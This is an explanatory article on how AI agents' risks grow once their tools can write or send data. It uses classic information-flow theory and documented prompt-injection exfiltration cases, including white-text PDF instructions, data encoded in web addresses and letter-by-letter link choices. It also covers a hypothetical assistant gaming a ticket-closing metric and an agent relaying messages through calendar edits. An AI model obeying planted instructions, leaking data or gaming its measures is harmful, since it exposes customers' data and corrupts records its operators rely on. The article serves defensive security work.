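# How the risks change when an AI agent gains tools that can write or send data

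## What an agent can do once its tools can write

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again until it has finished a task. A tool is an operation the model can call, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The model itself produces only text, so the agent can act on the world only through its tools.

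A read tool is meant only to fetch data. A write-capable tool changes stored state, sends data out, or both. When an agent has only read tools, somebody usually reads its answer before anything happens, and the worst outcomes are mostly wrong answers and private data on the wrong person's screen. With a write-capable tool, an error can reach a database or a stranger's inbox before anybody sees it. The US standards institute NIST drew a similar line in January 2026 when it limited its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* to agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel security threats. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates that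 tools that act on the outside world already make up most tool use.

### The tool call

Suppose an online shop has an AI support assistant that reads customers' tickets and attachments and can look up customer records, order history and internal staff notes. Its answers appear on the screen of a support employee, who decides what to tell the customer. The employee asks it whether the parcel mentioned in a ticket has shipped.

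1. The application sends the model the question together with a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents, works this way. The sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has the name get_weather, a one-line description and a single required input, the location.
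2. The model writes a structured request. Here it would contain the name of the order history tool and, as its argument, the customer's number.
3. Ordinary software reads the request and carries it out. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, puts it.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation, usually as text, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
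5. The model makes another call or writes its final answer.

The software that runs the call logs in to the order database with a credential, such as the employee's own login or an account the shop created for the assistant. The database checks that credential but can't tell whose idea the call was. If the assistant's account can open every customer's file, so can any call the model writes, whatever the employee asked. MCP lets a server offer fewer tools to a caller with fewer permissions, but somebody at the shop has to set those permissions.

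The tool boundary is where the model's text becomes a tool call and where the tool's result re-enters the model's context (the text available to the model when it writes). Both directions matter for security, because a call can query a database or send an email, and a result can add text that a stranger may have written to the same context as the user's request. In Anthropic's interface, the application returns tool results inside a message with the user role, in blocks that mark them as results. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show the user a call's inputs before running it, to catch malicious or accidental leaks. These are recommendations, and the protocol does not prescribe how an application interacts with its user.

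### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone other than its user. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software passes the text to the model. In the shop, anyone who can open a ticket can get text to the agent in the same way.

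Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the programmer's command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the employee's question and the customer's attachment. David C concludes that the problem may never be fully solved. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of classical security, a privileged program that somebody without its privileges manages to steer.

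Developers have responded mainly with training. Early models learned to follow instructions but not to choose between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) explains that newer models learn an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. This training helps. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It also reports that the most effective attacks now resemble con artists' tricks, using a plausible business email instead of the blunt commands of earlier attacks, and that filters usually miss them.

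*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why training leaves a gap. Applications mark each stretch of text with a tag for its role, such as user or tool. The researchers placed identical web text under each tag and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect on the model. The researchers then put real users' messages under the tool tag. In all four models tested, the classifiers still identified the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88%, which showed that the style of the text had outweighed its tag. Agents obeyed injected commands more often when the classifiers rated those commands as more likely to be user text. The four models were mid-sized, and the researchers left larger ones to future work.

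Even when nobody is attacking, models also resolve conflicts between instructions by criteria that no operator chose. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, for example over where to write a file, and changed only how each instruction arrived. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63% did when they came in separate messages. By a keyword count, at most 3% of these replies flagged the conflict or hedged about it. Open-weight models are not the strongest available, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial assistant. For anyone running one, the lack of warning is more worrying than which instruction the model follows, because a user who gets a fluent answer has no sign that the instructions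 conflicted.

Researchers are trying to give models a real separation between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (2025), which builds the separation into the model's architecture, tests it by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. For now, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary. In practice, according to David C, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker could with direct access to the agent's tools.

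### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort that damage under three properties, which US law defines and NIST's *information security*, a glossary entry, reproduces.

- **Confidentiality** means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. The shop loses it when one customer receives another customer's home address.
- **Integrity** means guarding against improper modification or destruction. The shop loses it when the delivery address on an account changes and nobody entitled to change it has asked.
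- **Availability** means timely and reliable access. The shop loses it when staff cannot open the order database for an afternoon.

An agent with only read tools mostly puts confidentiality at risk, though it can also harm availability by sending a database so many queries that it slows down for everyone. This is one reason MCP requires servers to limit the rate of calls. Write tools also put integrity at risk. Staff notice an outage at once, but a wrong address in a record looks exactly like a right one, so people and programs keep relying on it until a parcel goes missing.

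### What "write" lumps together

The word "write" covers several abilities, and a team that adds a tool ought to know which of them it is adding.

A tool that changes stored state can edit a record, move a file or cancel an order. It puts the data's integrity at risk and, if it can delete, the data's availability too. The damage is often reversible if somebody notices it and the old version still exists.

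A tool that sends data out threatens confidentiality, and a leak can't be undone. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, gives an example from programming. An agent reviews a code change proposed by a stranger, who has included a comment asking AI reviewers to upload a file that contains the user's private login key. If the agent complies, the user can restore every file on the machine from a checkpoint, but the stranger still has the key. Blocking network traffic to unapproved addresses would stop the upload. Outgoing messages can also do other damage. A reply to a customer, for example, may contain a false promise or a fraudulent link.

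A tool that runs arbitrary code lets an agent both write and send data, because a short program can edit files and open network connections, within the limits of the account and machine it runs on. Stein distinguishes such general-purpose tools, which he says also include control of a web browser, from narrow tools that do one job through one interface. A reviewer can learn roughly what a narrow tool can do from its description, but has to look at everything the account can access to know what an agent could do with a command line.

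A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it can write or send data. A tool for fetching web pages can send private data to whoever runs a site by including it in the address it requests. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker. An agent can also send information by editing something that another person can see. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) described an agent without email access that finds it can relay a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which the other person then reads.

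OpenAI's engineers therefore analyse agents by source and sink, terms from older software security. A source is any input through which an outsider can influence the agent, such as the shop's tickets and attachments. A sink is any tool argument or output channel through which data can leave or state can change. The web address passed to a fetch tool is a sink, even though the tool's name suggests that it only reads.

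### The support assistant gains two tools

The shop is pleased with its assistant and gives it a tool called send_reply, which takes a ticket number and a text. The tool emails the text to whoever opened the ticket, without going through an employee. Some months later the shop adds update_record, which takes a customer number, a field name and a new value. It can change addresses, order status and internal notes.

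Before the assistant has send_reply or update_record, an injected ticket can make it mislead the employee or show another customer's file on the employee's screen, and the harm goes further only if the employee acts on it. With send_reply, an attacker can open a ticket whose attachment asks for someone else's address and order history, and the assistant can look these up and send them to the attacker. Restricting replies to the person who opened the ticket does not help, because that person is the attacker. The assistant can also send an honest customer the wrong file by mistake, or promise a refund that the shop does not owe. With update_record, the assistant can change the email address on a victim's account, so that the shop's later messages go to the attacker, or mark an unshipped order as delivered. It can also write an attacker's instructions into the internal notes, then read them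 in a later session (one run of the agent with one continuous context) and treat them as the shop's own.

Even the mildest of these stages has a documented example. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent a test customer of the bank Bunq two cents with an injection in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a phishing message inside the banking app. Their firm sells protection against such attacks, but the mechanism is simple and required only an assistant that reads and answers. An assistant that can also send messages can be used to reach other people. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, recounts how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used a feature that emails customers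 a transcript of their chat to make customer-service chatbots send phishing messages to other people from the companies' own addresses.

### Where a bad write comes from

Outside attackers get most of the attention. An attacker may plant text in a ticket, as above, or may have tampered with the model much earlier, through poisoned training data or a hidden backdoor. NIST's request lists both.

An agent can do the same damage by mistake. Anthropic's reply to NIST gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* likewise treats accidental leaks of private data as a risk separate from prompt injection.

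The last source of harm is a model that pursues something its user did not ask for. NIST's notice lists models with misaligned objectives and models that exhibit "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. If the shop judges its assistant by the number of tickets closed, a model that games the measure might mark late orders "delivered" so that it can close the complaints. This behavior is not always easy to distinguish from a mistake. The agent that passed a message through a calendar invitation was pursuing its user's goal, but in a way the user had not thought to forbid. Anthropic argues that official frameworks have no category for such cases, because they define a security incident as something done "without lawful authority", and the agent had permission to edit the calendar.

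A shop that knows only about attackers will spend its money on filters that look for suspicious text in tickets. Those filters don't help when the assistant misreads an honest request or games a target, because the ticket contains nothing suspicious. The software behind update_record could instead require the customer to confirm any change of email address from the old address. That rule would block an unconfirmed change whatever led the model to request it. Stein makes the more general point that the model determines how strongly it tends to err or pursue the wrong goal, while its tools determine whether that tendency causes harm.

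## What theory says about adding a way to write or send

Computer scientists studied programs that could both read secrets and write files long before language models existed. In the 1970s, the US Air Force wanted many people to be able to share one computer that held classified material, but it could not assume that every program on it was trustworthy. Its researchers looked for rules about reading and writing that would hold however a program behaved. Such rules suit AI agents because people can apply them by listing an agent's tools, without knowing whose instructions it is following, which nobody can be sure of once the agent has read a stranger's text.

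### Where information may flow

Most access controls check one request at a time. The shop's database checks whether the assistant's account may open a customer's file, but it doesn't control where the contents go afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, separated the right to access information from the right to pass it on, and argued that a practical system has to control both.

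Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class. An arrow between two classes, A → B, means that information in class A may flow into class B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that no arrow allows. When a program combines values from classes A and B, the result belongs to A ⊕ B, the lowest class into which both may flow. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a result computed from a medical record and a financial record may go only to places cleared for both.

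Classes ordered in this way form a lattice, meaning that any two classes have a lowest class above them both and a highest class below them both. The arrows are transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure whenever each operation is secure on its own. This matters for an agent because nobody can list in advance every order in which it might call its tools.

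Under the rule for combining classes, everything a language model writes belongs to the combined class of everything the session has read, because anything in the context can affect any output. Suppose the assistant has opened the files of two customers, Ann and Ben. Whatever it writes next belongs to the class "Ann and Ben", and the shop may not send it to either of them, even if the text mentions only Ann's parcel. Some newer systems enforce information flow more precisely by tracking individual values outside the model.

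Information can also leak without anybody copying it. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She calls this an implicit flow. An agent produces one whenever its choice of action depends on private data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack that Ayush Paul found in 2026 on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool blocked addresses the model had composed, but it followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links letter by letter, and the links Claude chose revealed the user's name. Every address came from the site, so only Claude's choice between them conveyed the name. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

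### Secrecy and integrity pull in opposite directions

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave the Air Force a mathematical model of secrecy, which Bell refined in a later volume (1974). In the model, every program and file has a level, made up of a classification such as "secret" and a set of categories. A program may read only files at or below its own level. The *-property (read "star property") limits writing. If a program has one file open for reading and another for writing, the level of the file it writes to must be at least as high as the level of the file it reads.

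The *-property stops a program cleared for secrets from copying a secret file into an unclassified one, a leak that can happen even when every read is legitimate. Under this rule, information can move only upward in classification, even if the program is malicious. Bell allowed exemptions for trustworthy programs, but only after someone had demonstrated that they would not cause the kind of leak the rule exists to prevent. A human support employee has a similar exemption in practice, since she reads private files and writes to outsiders all day, and the shop relies on her not to put private information in the wrong message. When the shop gives its assistant send_reply, it grants the model the same exemption without anyone having demonstrated that the model won't cause such leaks.

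These rules do nothing to prevent sabotage. They let a program with no clearance add text to a top secret file, because the information is moving upward. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, illustrated this problem with a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single level cannot express both requirements. Biba therefore gave each file a separate integrity level, based on how much damage a malicious change could do, and reversed the rules.

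| | Secrecy (Bell and LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba's strict policy) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | at or below its own level | at or above its own level |
| A program may write | at or above its own level | at or below its own level |
| Information moves | only upward | only downward |
| The rules prevent | leaks | corruption |

The two sets of levels have to stay separate. Ray's (2018) lecture slides show that if one label serves both purposes, the rules conflict and no information can flow between classes.

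Biba compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poisoned food. A limit on writing stops direct sabotage. In indirect sabotage, the attacker changes something that the victim will later read of their own accord, and only a limit on reading stops it. Prompt injection is indirect sabotage, with the ticket as the poison.

*Integrity*, a lecture from Purdue University, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can corrupt a file without reading anything. Keeping private data away from an agent therefore prevents leaks of that data but does little to protect the records the agent can change.

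Biba proposed several policies, and each would have a different effect on the shop's assistant.

- Under the strict policy in the table, an assistant trusted to edit customer records could not read customers' tickets. It would be safe from injected tickets and of no use to the support desk.
- Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The assistant would lose update_record on opening its first ticket. Biba admitted that the policy behaves disagreeably, because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by starting afresh. For an agent, that means a new session with none of the old text in its context.
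- Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keeps its level, so the program itself has to check what it reads. An assistant that keeps update_record after opening a ticket is working under this policy, with a language model doing the checking.

A session that has read both a stranger's ticket and a customer's file has high secrecy and low integrity. The secrecy rules allow it to write only to places that outsiders can't read, and the integrity rules allow it to write only to places that nobody relies on without checking. When the assistant had only read tools, its output was a draft on an employee's screen, which meets both conditions. With send_reply it can break the secrecy rules, and with update_record it can break the integrity rules.

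Biba's policies also assume that someone has already verified that the program they protect behaves properly. Nobody can yet verify a large language model in that sense, so even the strict policy would not stop an assistant from entering a wrong address after misreading an honest request.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a different weakness in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Users of a shared computer could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write there, even though the user had none.

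The compiler had authority from both the user and the operator, and no way to show which of them it was acting for when it wrote to a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing records.

Willison gives a modern case, an exploit of GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker could file an issue in a public repository, and an agent working for the repository's owner would read it. The agent could then retrieve information from the owner's private repositories and publish it in a proposed code change. The owner was entitled to do everything the agent did, so checking the owner's credential would not reveal a problem at any step.

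Capabilities would help the shop. When a ticket arrives, the shop's software could start a session with a token for only the record of the customer who opened it. An injected ticket from Ann then could not affect Ben's record. But an employee may also ask the agent to find which of today's fifty tickets concern late parcels and update the affected orders. That session needs tokens for fifty customers, and the model chooses among them after reading text from all fifty. Separate tokens no longer prevent confusion when one context contains every customer's text, which is why David C calls a language model inherently confusable.

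### Two rules that count capabilities

Applying the older theory in full would mean labeling every file, message and user, and few businesses have such labels. Two recent rules of thumb only require a developer to count what an agent can do.

Willison's lethal trifecta (2025) is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. Willison doesn't accept a filter as a substitute for removing one of them. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that rate a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. He thinks external communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove, and cites ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode as an example, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests but doesn't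 remove prompt injections from the content.

Willison's trifecta rule is more lenient than the *-property, which forbids an agent that has read private data from writing to outsiders even if no attacker is involved. The trifecta rule allows such writing as long as the agent reads nothing untrusted, because no outsider can then steer it. The agent might still send the wrong file by mistake.

The trifecta also covers only theft. In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails a user's assistant and asks it to forward the user's password reset emails and then delete them from the inbox. If the user takes away the assistant's ability to send email, the passwords are safe, but the assistant can still delete the messages.

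Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third element to include such changes. The name comes from a rule that the developers of the Chromium browser adopted in 2019. As Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes it, code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

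- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must validate them in another reliable way. Meta illustrates the permitted pairs with an email assistant and three other imagined agents.

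An AB agent reads untrusted content and private data, so the developer restricts what it can do. The email assistant may write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft before it is sent. A travel assistant may search the web and use personal details, but the user confirms each booking and payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. How well this last restriction works depends on which sources count as trusted. In Paul's attack on Claude, the links that leaked the user's name came from a page the tool had already fetched.

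An AC agent reads untrusted content and acts on the outside world, so the developer keeps private data and sensitive systems away from it. Meta's example is a research assistant that can fill in web forms and send requests to any site. It runs in an isolated browser with no saved logins, and the user is told how the information in their request might be shared.

A BC agent works with private data and can act on it, so the developer controls what it reads. The BC version of the email assistant opens only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. A programming agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material that has been filtered by author, and people review anything the filter wrongly blocks. Both designs depend on trusted authors writing only trustworthy text, but a close friend may well forward a stranger's email.

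The support desk can realistically choose only AB. It cannot give up A because its tickets come from strangers, or B because the assistant could not answer most tickets without customer records. Under the rule, an employee should therefore approve the assistant's messages and updates before they take effect.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. An agent could begin as AC, browse the web, and then switch permanently to reading internal systems with its communication disabled. Meta mentions only communication here, but C also includes changing state. Any injection the agent picked up on the web is still in its context after the switch, so the developer would also need to remove tools such as update_record.

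According to Meta, the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection such as misinformation in an answer. An agent that follows the rule can still fail if its user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also expects some popular uses not to fit the rule easily, such as background processes where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It describes the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

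### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state because it dealt with the trifecta's main gap. But Meta's original diagram marked the AC pair "safe", and he soon objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to any private data. He made the objection in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, where he also remarked that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The asymmetry in Purdue's lecture supports his objection. If the shop gave an agent tickets and update_record but no way to look anything up, the agent could still overwrite every address in the database.

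One of the rule's creators replied in the same discussion that property B covers any sensitive system, including one that holds no private data. An AC agent may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. He also said that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and is not sufficient for security. Meta changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

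The clarification fixes the rule but changes how a developer has to count. If B includes every system in which a bad write would matter, then most useful write tools involve both B and C. An agent with update_record has both, even if it can't read customer files, and has all three as soon as it reads a ticket. A developer who takes B to mean only private data will count two and conclude that the agent can run unattended.

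Counting properties within a single session can also miss an attack that passes through two agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents can only read tickets, sort them and write a summary of each into the internal notes. The shop counts two properties, A and C. A second agent reads the notes and the customer records and sends replies. The shop considers the notes harmless because they are internal, so it again counts two, B and C. An attacker's instruction in a ticket can still reach the second agent through the notes, and that agent can read the customer records and send them out. Researchers call the general technique memory poisoning. *Agents Rule of Two*, a 2025 commentary on Meta's text, raises the related question of whether "change state" includes an agent's own internal state.

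A commenter in the frontpage discussion suggested tracking taint, a label for data or sessions influenced by an untrusted source. If a tainted session writes a note, the note and any later session that reads it become tainted too. In the shop, the second agent would then count as having all three properties.

Biba considered much the same idea in 1977, in a version of the low-water mark policy that lowers the level of the files a program modifies. He judged it ill-suited to computer systems. The policy makes improper changes visible but doesn't prevent them, and since levels never rise, careless use can bring every program and file down to the lowest level. The same problem came up in the discussion when somebody asked whether a company could trust the data in its customer database. Willison replied that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, including whatever arrives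 through a form. The questioner pointed out that this makes any customer database that has ever stored an email untrusted, even though it may be the data a business trusts most.

The commenter who proposed taint tracking would replace the yes-or-no label with a score that a person's review could raise. That would keep more agents running, but somebody would have to decide how much a review should raise the score. The commenter acknowledged that a reviewer may miss instructions that an attacker has encoded so that people cannot see them.

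### Counting routes through the support assistant

Developers can use the Rule of Two to check whether an agent has crossed a risk threshold, but not to measure how much risk a new tool adds. Source-sink analysis can give a rough measure. According to the lecture slides from UT Austin, every attack pairs a source of influence with a dangerous sink. Theft also needs a private store to take data from, so the number of theft routes is the number of sources times the number of private stores times the number of outward sinks, which carry data out. Corruption needs only a source and a sink that changes state, so the number of private stores doesn't affect the number of corruption routes.

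The shop's assistant has two sources (tickets and attachments) and three private stores (customer records, order history and internal staff notes). With only read tools, it has no outward sink, so there are 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 theft routes. Adding the send_reply tool creates one sink and therefore 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 routes, including one from an attachment through the staff notes to an email.

The tool update_record adds two corruption routes, one from tickets and one from attachments. It also adds theft routes, even though it doesn't send data. An attacker can use it to plant instructions in customer records for a later session to read, which makes those records a third source and raises the number of theft routes to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

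| Tools | Sources | Private stores | Outward sinks | Theft routes | Corruption routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tools only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With send_reply | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| With update_record as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The count includes only the two corruption routes that start with outside material. A planted record could then steer the assistant into changing another record, which would be a third route. The count also treats everything update_record can edit as one new source, so a developer who listed order status and staff notes separately would get higher totals.

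Because the numbers multiply, some controls remove far more routes than others. If the shop stops the assistant from opening attachments, the number of theft routes falls from nine to six. If it closes send_reply, the only outward sink, the number falls to zero, which explains Willison's advice to cut off the way out. The two corruption routes would remain because they don't pass through send_reply. Adding a second outward sink, such as a tool for posting to the shop's public forum, would double the number of theft routes from nine to eighteen.

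These counts don't reflect how likely a route is to work or how much harm it could do. A route that works once in ten thousand attempts counts the same as one that works every time, and a route that exposes a home address counts the same as one that exposes a routine purchase. The zero in the first row also assumes that no read tool or display leaks data. According to Willison, even an image that loads or a link that the user clicks can carry data out. If the employee's screen loads images from web addresses in the assistant's answers, the screen is an outward sink, and the assistant had six theft routes before anybody installed send_reply. Similarly, the count of sources assumes that customers can't type their own delivery instructions into their records. If they can, those records were a source from the beginning.

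### Instruction, data-flow and judgment integrity

Counting routes shows where an attacker could get in, but not how the agent's action would go wrong. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a compiler in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. A compiler turns a program into machine operations and must preserve its meaning, and an agent turns a user's request into tool calls. They use "integrity" to mean that the result stays faithful to what the user intended, and identify three ways untrusted data can break it.

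Instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent violates this requirement if, when asked to summarise an email, it obeys a line in the email telling it to forward all the user's files. Users may delegate, so if a user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorised within that task.

Data-flow integrity requires the data in a tool call to go only where its origin allows. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. An injected instruction in a log file makes the agent include settings from a private file that holds credentials. The user wanted to email that teammate, so only the contents are wrong. US law would define this as a loss of confidentiality, so the researchers use "integrity" much more broadly than the law does.

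Judgment integrity requires an agent's decisions to withstand manipulation by what it reads, even when the text contains no instruction. A paper under review might say that leading experts consider it the best work in its field, and a reviewing agent might raise its score. Qu and colleagues express the condition as

J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to assess, δ is added text that has no bearing on the correct answer, and J is the agent's decision. The decision should be the same with the added text as without it.

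All three can fail in the shop. A ticket may instruct the assistant to change the email address on someone else's account. A reply to Ann may include Ben's address. A customer may write at length about their years of loyalty and how the manager always approves their returns, and the assistant may then decide to mark an order "returned" when the shop has received nothing.

The paper adds a fourth condition, tool integrity, for tools that are malicious. Its example is a third-party image generator containing hidden code that steals the user's login key. Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are sufficient, because at each step an agent either reasons, constructs a tool call or executes one, and the conditions cover every way an attacker could corrupt these operations. The argument covers only attacks, so an agent that misunderstands a request to delete some emails and deletes too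 many can still satisfy all four conditions.

Software outside the model can check the names and arguments of tool calls, so developers can largely enforce instruction and data-flow integrity, but the restrictions limit what the agent can do. For example, an agent that must plan its actions before reading any untrusted text cannot do tasks in which the plan depends on that text. Judgment integrity is harder to enforce because the agent has to weigh the untrusted text as evidence, so developers cannot keep it from the model. The formula also assumes that someone can tell which text is irrelevant. That is easy if the question is whether a parcel has shipped. But when the shop is deciding on a goodwill refund, a customer's long loyalty may be a good reason to grant it, and the assistant has to judge whether the customer's claim of loyalty is true.

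With update_record, the assistant can act on a misplaced judgment of this kind before any employee looks up the order. A check on instructions or data flow wouldn't block the change, because the assistant is using a permitted tool on a ticket it was supposed to handle, and no private data leaves the shop. Biba's strict policy would prevent the change, but only by keeping the assistant from reading the ticket. The shop can still protect itself by checking the claim against something the customer didn't write. For instance, it could accept the status "returned" only after the warehouse has scanned the parcel.

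## Researchers' demonstrations of how data leaves

Exfiltration means moving private data to someone who isn't entitled to it. Researchers who demonstrate it on commercial agents nearly always begin by putting instructions in an email, a support ticket or a document. The agent reads them during an ordinary task, then collects private data that its user is allowed to see. The demonstrations differ in how the data gets out. The cases below cover six routes, and most people would call only the first one sending.

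### Sending a message

An agent with an email or chat tool can put private data in a message and address it to the attacker. The shop's send_reply tool would allow this. The closest recent demonstration concerns Agentforce, the agents that Salesforce builds into its customer database software. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that the security firm Zenity planted instructions through a public web form for sales enquiries, which created an ordinary record in the database. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process that record, the agent followed the instructions. It could post replies in the company's Slack discussions without asking anyone to confirm them or making clear who had prompted them.

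Zenity showed that an outsider could use the flaw to send phishing messages to a company's staff through the company's own agent. The planted record stayed in the database, so any later request about it could trigger the instructions. Salesforce had fixed the whole attack chain by 21 September 2026, and risky actions in Slack now need a user's confirmation by default.

Vendors tend to guard email tools first because their danger is obvious. According to Microsoft's documentation, for instance, its office agent Copilot Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts a message. That may be why most recent demonstrations use less obvious routes.

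### Web addresses that carry data

Any web address that an agent opens can carry data to whoever runs the site, because the server usually keeps the full address in a log. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram demonstrated this on Notion, a program for shared notes and documents, within a day or so of Notion releasing its new agents. According to Willison, Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. When a user asked the agent to summarise the PDF, the agent read a list of clients, joined their names and revenues into one string, and entered a web address ending in that string into Notion's search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the data went to the attacker's server. Willison suggested that Notion could block this method by making the tool refuse addresses.

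*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in 2026 by PromptArmor, a firm that assesses the security of AI products, describes an attack on Rovo, the agent in Atlassian's software for tracking projects and storing documents. The user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes the agent add the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and then open that address. Nothing in Rovo stopped it from opening an address it had composed itself. Administrators could turn off web search for their whole organisation, but Rovo still kept the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published it more than two months later, when Atlassian still had not fixed it.

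Anthropic had closed this gap in Claude's tool for fetching pages, but in July 2026 Ayush Paul got around the block with links that Claude followed letter by letter. His site showed the trap only to Claude, so a person who checked it would have seen a different page. *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post by אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, calculates how much information the links could carry. Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen, so each choice conveyed log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. About 30 choices, or 143 bits, were enough for a name, an employer and a home town. Paul had never told Claude the town. Claude had inferred it from the name of a school programming contest, so the attack leaked an inference as well as stored data.

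More generally, an agent that makes k calls and picks each one from n options that an outsider can tell apart conveys up to

k × log₂ n bits.

A tool with one fixed address (n = 1) leaks nothing through the choice of address, although the timing and number of calls could still reveal something. With two possible addresses, a single call can disclose whether Ann has ever asked for a refund. If the model can write the address freely, one call can send a whole paragraph of her file. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched, which makes Claude somewhat less able to browse sites with several pages.

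A read tool is therefore a sink if the model chooses its arguments and an outsider can observe them. The shop's order lookup tool meets only the first condition, because the assistant writes the customer's number but only the shop's database receives it. A tool that checked delivery times on any website the model named would meet both, but a developer who sorted tools by whether they change anything would still classify it as a read tool.

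### Images and links that load later

Data can also leave when other software makes the web request, such as a program that loads the images in the agent's answer. These attacks are often called zero-click, because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks When TTPs Resurface Across Platforms* dates researcher Johann Rehberger's demonstration of the technique on Microsoft's Bing chatbot to June 2023.

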